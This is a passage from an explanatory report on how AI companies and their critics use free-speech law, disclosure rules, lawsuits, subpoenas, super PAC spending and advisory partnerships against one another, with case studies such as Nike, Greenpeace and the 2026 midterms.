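The US Constitution does not protect commercial speech (roughly, speech that promotes a product or business to customers) if it is misleading, but it strongly protects arguments about public questions, even bad arguments. AI executives often promote their products and argue about public questions in the same interview.

California's highest court faced this problem in 2002 in a case against Nike. An activist, Marc Kasky, had sued the company under the unfair competition law over press releases and letters that defended the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The court ruled that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because the company was describing its own business to an audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without deciding the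 question, and Nike settled for $1.5m before any trial on whether its statements were true.

OpenAI's descriptions of its own testing resemble Nike's descriptions of its factories. An essay by Altman on whether superintelligence would be good for humanity is closer to political argument, even though OpenAI benefits if people agree with it. Campaigners who sue a company therefore have a stronger case when they challenge its statements about its products and practices than when they challenge its opinions about the future.

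Companies also use the Constitution to resist laws that make them speak. In December 2025, Musk's company xAI sued California over a law requiring AI developers to reveal what data they train on. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that forced disclosure was unconstitutional and would destroy its trade secrets. Disclosure laws are the main way to counter vague claims, so a broad ruling for a company in such a case could also weaken enforcement against misleading statements.

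### When a warning becomes evidence

Courts usually don't accept statements made outside the courtroom as evidence that what was said is true. They make an exception when one side in a case uses the other side's own statements against it, so a developer's opponents can easily use its warnings. More specific warnings are more useful to them.

This makes candour more expensive. In the earlier example, publishing accurate information left a company $20m worse off than saying nothing. If a candid warning also adds a 5% chance of losing $500m in a lawsuit that relies on it, the expected cost of candour rises by $25m, to $45m. Any reward meant to offset that cost would have to be more than twice as large as before.

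After the Californian ruling, Nike announced that it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. Nike had an incentive to blame the ruling, and one company's decision does not show how AI developers would behave. But AI developers' safety reports contain many more damaging admissions than a typical corporate responsibility report.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks to investors. The nonprofits' suit may therefore do little to discourage warnings like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. It is more likely to discourage voluntary statements, such as an executive's estimate of the risk or a detailed report of a failed test.

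The law has dealt with similar problems. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, American courts generally do not let the injured person use the repair to prove the shop was careless, because that would discourage repairs. In 1998 Congress gave companies limited protection when they published information about whether their computers would fail at the start of 2000. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a voluntary safety disclosure as proof of the danger it describes, while still letting them obtain the underlying records and sue if the disclosure was false. However, a company could disclose a danger mainly to keep it out of court, so the protection would have to be narrow.

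### From deception to opinion

The FTC's use of deception law on contested questions has led to a dispute over its powers. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI companies that "steer" their models' answers. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and it targeted a Colorado law that opponents say would force companies to alter their models' answers in the name of preventing discrimination. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that an executive order had told the agency to address such state laws, and that its earlier AI work had mostly concerned false claims about what AI could do.

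In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies present their systems as accurate and helpful, so users expect the best answer available. On this view, a company that secretly steers its system towards another aim misleads them. The agency says this can apply even when the company is trying to obey a state law, though truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent the deception.

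This reasoning is clearly right in some cases. A company that promised impartial shopping advice but secretly trained its model to recommend its advertisers' products would be deceiving its customers. The reasoning becomes problematic when the agency has to decide which answers to disputed questions are accurate.

*Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two digital rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains the problem in more detail. People can check individual facts in a model's answer, but the model has no neutral original state for a developer to restore. After the first stage of training, it isn't much use to anyone until developers choose how it should behave.

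The groups also object to the FTC's examples, which include a developer correcting for what it sees as "historical injustices" or pursuing "equity". These examples come from one side of a political argument. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer if they claim to report the truth.

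In its submission, Cato reaches much the same conclusion from a different political starting point, and asks whether the FTC could have punished Fox News for calling itself "Fair & Balanced". Cato also argues that the proposal could treat a safeguard as deception. Anthropic sent questions about certain dangerous subjects from its Fable 5 model to less capable ones, and Cato says this could count as deceptive because users got a worse answer than they expected. The argument is weaker if Anthropic told users about the change, since the FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception.

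EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) separately objects that obeying a state law is not deceptive and that only Congress can override such laws. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. But a company that fears an investigation might change its model anyway, and then no court would test the theory.

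The three digital rights groups accept that the FTC can act against AI companies' false claims about security, billing, data and marketing, but they would limit its power over deception to specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. Under that limit, the agency could punish a developer for falsely telling customers that it monitored its experiments, but not for predicting that superintelligence will be safe. This may frustrate campaigners who think such predictions are reckless, but an agency that could punish a company for being too optimistic about AI could also, after a change of government, punish one for warning too strongly about its risks.

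## How companies fight back

A company can answer its critics by correcting the claim they object to, but weakening the critics may be cheaper. In the earlier example, a misleading claim worth $100m was expected to lose money when the chance of exposure was 30%, because exposure would cost $500m. If the company could scare off or distract enough critics to halve that chance, the claim would have an expected value of $25m. The company could spend anything less than $25m on fighting critics and still do better than if it dropped the claim. A company that has told the truth may fight back too, because false accusations can cost it just as much.

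### Lawsuits against critics

Some companies respond to critics with a SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation"), a lawsuit meant to burden critics with the cost of defending themselves. It can work even if the company loses, because legal fees can exceed a small group's annual budget, and other critics who see this may keep quiet. But companies also sue critics who have lied about them, and outsiders often can't tell the two kinds of lawsuit apart.

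The most expensive recent case arose from protests in 2016 and 2017, when thousands of people joined the Standing Rock Sioux tribe in opposing construction of the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil from North Dakota. The developer, Energy Transfer, sued the environmental group Greenpeace in federal court in 2017, under the same racketeering law that the Justice Department had used against Philip Morris. A judge dismissed the case in 2019, and within days the company sued again in a North Dakota court. Energy Transfer's chairman, Kelcy Warren, had said in a television interview that money was not his main aim and that he wanted to send a message about unlawful protest.

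In March 2025 a jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay Energy Transfer about $667m, more than twice the $300m the company had originally claimed. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that the jury found Greenpeace at fault for inciting illegal acts and publishing false statements that harmed the company's reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345m.

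Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that many local people had bad memories of the protests or depended on the energy industry, and that mailers attacking the protests had circulated before the trial. Gion refused on 2 November 2026, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial. Greenpeace is appealing to the state's supreme court.

Greenpeace (2026) calls the case a SLAPP, while Energy Transfer says the ruling confirms that Greenpeace is responsible for the harm it caused. Warren's remark is consistent with a SLAPP, but also with a lawsuit meant to deter sabotage. The jury sided with the company after more than three weeks of evidence, which would be unusual if the suit were baseless. Even if the verdict was right, an award this large could frighten groups that have said nothing false.

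Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a court end a weak case early. California's works in three steps:

1. The defendant shows that the lawsuit is about speech or petitioning on a public issue.
2. The court normally pauses demands for documents, and the company has to show that it has enough evidence to have a real chance of winning.
3. If the company fails, the court dismisses the claim and the company pays the defendant's legal costs.

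North Dakota has no such law. Greenpeace did better in California against Resolute Forest Products, a Canadian paper company that had sued over criticism of its logging. A federal court there dismissed most of the case in 2019 and later ordered Resolute to pay about $816,000 in legal costs. The rest lasted until 2023, seven years after Resolute sued.

These laws do not protect a critic if the company has good evidence that the critic knowingly published a falsehood. Companies can use them too, but California generally doesn't let a business use its law to defend statements about its own products or to block an enforcement suit by the state. California's law would therefore give little help to an AI developer accused of false advertising.

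Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, relying partly on new European rules against SLAPPs. The case moved forward in June 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*). But in August, Gion ordered the group to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota lawsuit lacked a legal basis and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict, which makes a countersuit abroad an uncertain defence.

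Some lawyers attended the North Dakota trial to look for violations of due process. The Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace Trial Monitoring Committee describes them on its website as independent, though it also says there that free speech is at stake for all advocates. Campaigners can do more to protect themselves before they publish, by checking each fact, keeping the evidence for it and buying insurance. The "truth" campaign beat Lorillard largely because nobody disputed its facts.

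### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also burden critics without suing them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its plans to become a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. The question was reasonable for some of them, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10m in 2015. Encode and The Midas Project said they had taken no money from him.

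However, OpenAI asked for much more than information about Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, the Californian safety law. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and former employees. He also said that insurers then refused to cover the group. OpenAI would have learned a lot about its opponents' political work from these requests, whether or not Musk was behind it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that it didn't seem great.

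Anti-SLAPP laws offer little help here, because they mainly protect people who are being sued, and these groups were only asked for evidence. Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over its messages. According to Calvin, OpenAI never asked the court to enforce the demand. American courts can also limit such requests, because the Supreme Court has recognised since 1958 that forcing a group to reveal its supporters can deter people from joining. Going public also helped, because the story embarrassed OpenAI. But a group still needs a lawyer to write the objection.

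### Election money

Companies and their investors can also try to influence who writes the rules. One way to do this in the US is to fund a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC can spend so much against one politician who favours regulation that others hesitate to support it. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry used this method in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake, which served as a model for the AI industry.

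Two networks backed by AI money opposed each other in the 2026 elections to Congress:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funders | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
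| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The industry argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). This is a real drawback, but overriding state laws would remove rules such as SB 53 unless Congress replaced them with something similar.

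Election filings show that Leading the Future received $125m from the funders in the table (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Anthropic gave $40m to Public First Action, a non-profit that passed a total of $24.3m to the three super PACs in its network. Amodei personally gave the network $1m.

Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a condition may make less difference than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its other money for elections. Outsiders can't easily check whose money paid for what, since Public First Action does not have to name its donors.

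The two networks spent $50.7m on the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. They spent $21.3m of this (42%) for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was seeking the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Bores co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1m from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15m from Public First for him.

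Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result kept a prominent supporter of regulation out of Congress, as Leading the Future wanted, but did not put an opponent of regulation in his place. It is also hard to credit the group's money with the result, because the other side spent nearly twice as much.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Voters could easily have missed what these campaigns were about. One advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use. Its narrator said of the immigration enforcement agency, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Wright pointed out for CNN that the group behind the advertisement had Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its backers, which voters who disliked Palantir were unlikely to guess.

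Bores, who says he left Palantir over its work for the agency, sent a letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory. The super PAC did not back down, according to City & State (2026).

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm praised a Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior", after Donald Trump's slogan, while its Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Public First's two arms contradicted each other similarly. A victory for either network's candidates would therefore be weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. The advertisements do not show that either network lied about AI, since political groups often choose whatever message they think will win.

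Leading the Future's two arms, Think Big and American Mission, also made it difficult to see who produced their advertisements. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for openness in political funding, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4m, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1m, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

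Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that these were shell companies hiding the firms that did the work, and that the law required the super PACs to name those firms. It suggests that the firms wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation. These allegations are about who received the money. The super PACs' main donors were already public.

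### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79m across 68 House and Senate seats. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8m, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

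These results partly reflect a backlash against Republicans, not just against the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by AI money lost, regardless of which network had supported them. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation in particular, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

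A super PAC's own figures can be even more misleading. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Giving a little money to many safe candidates raises the success rate and may earn their gratitude. It can also make other politicians overestimate what the group could do to them.

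Campaigners tried several defences against Leading the Future. In *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations asked five Democrats by name to disavow its endorsement. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* explains that the boycott's organisers assembled more than 50 groups behind a pledge for politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that had helped to rally technology workers, announced $1.2m of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future supported, according to Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026).

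Pressure from employees had the clearest effect. The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50m. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn of 2026 that he had no plans to give the second $25m, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the elections with just over $20m, so it can continue without that donation for some time.

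### Dividing opponents

Critics of AI companies disagree about which harms matter most. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why such disagreements might help the companies. The paper is mainly about AI replacing human workers. Artists have already lost income, while people in other jobs may see no reason to help them until it is too late.

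In the model, a movement that wants to restrict AI has split into m equal parts, and its opponents into n parts. The opponents have s times the movement's total strength, which includes money, people and public support. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the movement wins each battle with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + sm/n)

Each defeat loses the movement one part, and each victory gains it one. The conflict ends when either side has nothing left. If x stands for sm/n, the movement's chance of winning overall is

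q = (1 − xᵐ) ÷ (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)

(If x is exactly 1, the chance is m ÷ (m + n).) Splitting up has one advantage, which is that the movement can lose a battle and survive. The disadvantage is that each part is weaker. The formula gives these results against opponents who are fully united:

| Parts in the movement | Chance of winning if opponents are twice as strong | Chance of winning if opponents are a quarter as strong |
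|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 80% |
| 2 | 24% | 86% |
| 3 | 17% | 85% |

Unity is therefore the best strategy against a strong enough opponent, but not always against a weak one.

Park and Tegmark then ask when the parts would agree to unite. Uniting has an immediate cost, c, such as the time it takes to agree on demands. If V is what victory is worth to a group today, it should unite when

(chance of winning if united − chance if divided) × V > c

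Merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning against opponents twice as strong by about 9.5 percentage points. A group that values victory at $1m should accept a cost of up to $95,000 to merge. It will accept less if it cares little about the future, underestimates the threat, or thinks the cause is hopeless. A company can encourage all these attitudes, for example by calling its technology both harmless and inevitable.

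One historical example is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation that American can, bottle and drinks companies helped to found in 1953, the year Vermont banned the sale of beer in throwaway bottles. Its best-known advertisement, from 1971, showed a man in Native American dress weeping at rubbish by a road and ended with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." The message encouraged people who disliked litter to blame one another rather than the companies that made the packaging. Several environmental groups advised the organisation but left in the 1970s when its leaders fought laws requiring deposits on bottles.

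The example fits the model but does not test it. Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary, and they chose cases of division instead of comparing many united and divided movements. The model also assumes that a movement has a fixed total strength, which its parts can divide and recombine. In practice, a joint campaign may lose supporters who dislike its new partners, and a protest group may help a more moderate one by staying separate.

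The largest assumption is that the parts share an interest in the same victory. In the model, some members can lose from a victory, but it does not establish which real groups would gain. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence and someone who wants fairer hiring software may both distrust AI companies but want different laws. Kayser-Bril's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms implies that the two causes compete for attention.

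There is some evidence that concerns about AI catastrophe and about AI's immediate harms need not compete for the public's attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether the two concerns compete for donations or for politicians' time.

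Campaigners have sometimes avoided the problem by uniting only on a particular demand. In 2025 child safety groups, trade unions, AI safety organisations and state officials of both parties all opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Uniting was easier because they did not have to agree on why states should be free to regulate AI. The Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

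### Partnership and access

A company can also offer its critics seats on an advisory board, research grants or early access to its products. Critics who accept may learn things that outsiders can't and persuade the company to change. But they may also soften their criticism to keep these benefits, and the company can cite their involvement as a sign of its good intentions.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes, though it praised some of its research. A group can defend itself by leaving, but it can do so only once and then loses whatever influence it had.

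Governments can get into the same position. The treaty that most countries have signed to reduce smoking, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, tries to prevent this. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The guidelines adopted in 2008 explain what this means:

- Officials should meet tobacco companies only when they need to in order to regulate them, and in public where possible.
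- Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry.
- People with interests in the industry should not work on tobacco policy.
- Companies should have to provide accurate information about their products and activities, including lobbying.

Governments that followed the rule could not have treated tobacco companies as one of two legitimate sides, the way the Institute of Medicine's consultation appeared to.

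Many governments have only partly followed the guidelines on dealing with the tobacco industry, according to a review of countries' official reports by Gary Fooks and colleagues. In 2023 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission because most of its departments did not systematically publish their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile, covered 90 countries that year. Scores had worsened in 43 countries and improved in 29.

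The index, compiled by opponents of the tobacco industry, measures the industry's interference rather than smoking. Nobody has isolated the effect of Article 5.3 on smoking, because countries that take it seriously also tend to have higher tobacco taxes and stricter advertising bans. It is therefore easier to show that governments struggle to follow the rule than to measure its benefits.

### Whether AI needs a similar rule

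The argument for copying Article 5.3 is that AI companies have a lot of influence over the people who would regulate them. In 2024 the US government set up a 22-member board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, and its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. They knew the subject well but had a great deal to gain from the advice they gave. Officials who hope for a job at one of these companies have a similar conflict of interest.

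The guidelines rest on the principle that the interests of the tobacco industry and public health conflict irreconcilably. Cigarettes kill many people who use them exactly as intended, so a successful tobacco company does harm almost by definition. AI, by contrast, has many beneficial uses, and a developer may sincerely want regulation, or at least want its competitors held to the same precautions.

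Governments also depend on AI companies' expertise far more than they depended on the tobacco industry's. The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if it works with the developer. If it had to avoid partnerships and minimise contact, it might write rules that were easy to evade or did nothing for safety. Banning anyone with past industry ties from working on AI policy would also exclude former employees who left in protest.

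A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Governments could publish their meetings with AI companies, bar people who own shares in those companies from deciding policy, and refuse to accept voluntary promises as a substitute for law. Company engineers could still explain how a model works and answer regulators' questions in writing, so that others could check what they said. Compulsory access for government testers would also be better than access by invitation, because a company could not withdraw it after a bad report.

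Such a rule should apply to everyone with a financial interest. If it restricted OpenAI's lobbyists but not a campaign group funded by Anthropic, it would favour one company over another.

### Who pays the critics

AI companies and their allies say their critics have vested interests too. OpenAI suspected Musk, who owns a rival developer, of backing its opponents. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it.

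Some of these ties are real. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research and advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded many AI safety organisations, also invested early in Anthropic. Both were worried about AI before they invested, so their shares do not explain their views. But a group they fund might still hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and readers can't take that into account unless they know about the ties.

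Campaigners could deal with much of this by publishing the names of their large donors, how much of their budget each one provides, any conditions on the money, and whether the donor has a stake in an AI company. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't funding The Midas Project if the company had simply asked. A public list of donors would already have shown this, and OpenAI would have had less excuse for a subpoena.

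Disclosing funding would let journalists see when several apparently separate organisations depend on the same donor. It would not show whether a group's claims are true. It also would not remove the selection effect that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in industry funding, since a donor could still make one side of a debate more prominent by supporting people who already hold that view.

Naming donors can also expose supporters of an unpopular cause to harassment, and an employee of an AI company who gives to its critics could lose their job. Campaign groups could protect these people by withholding the names of individuals who give less than, say, $5,000. They should still name every company that gives them money, however small the gift.
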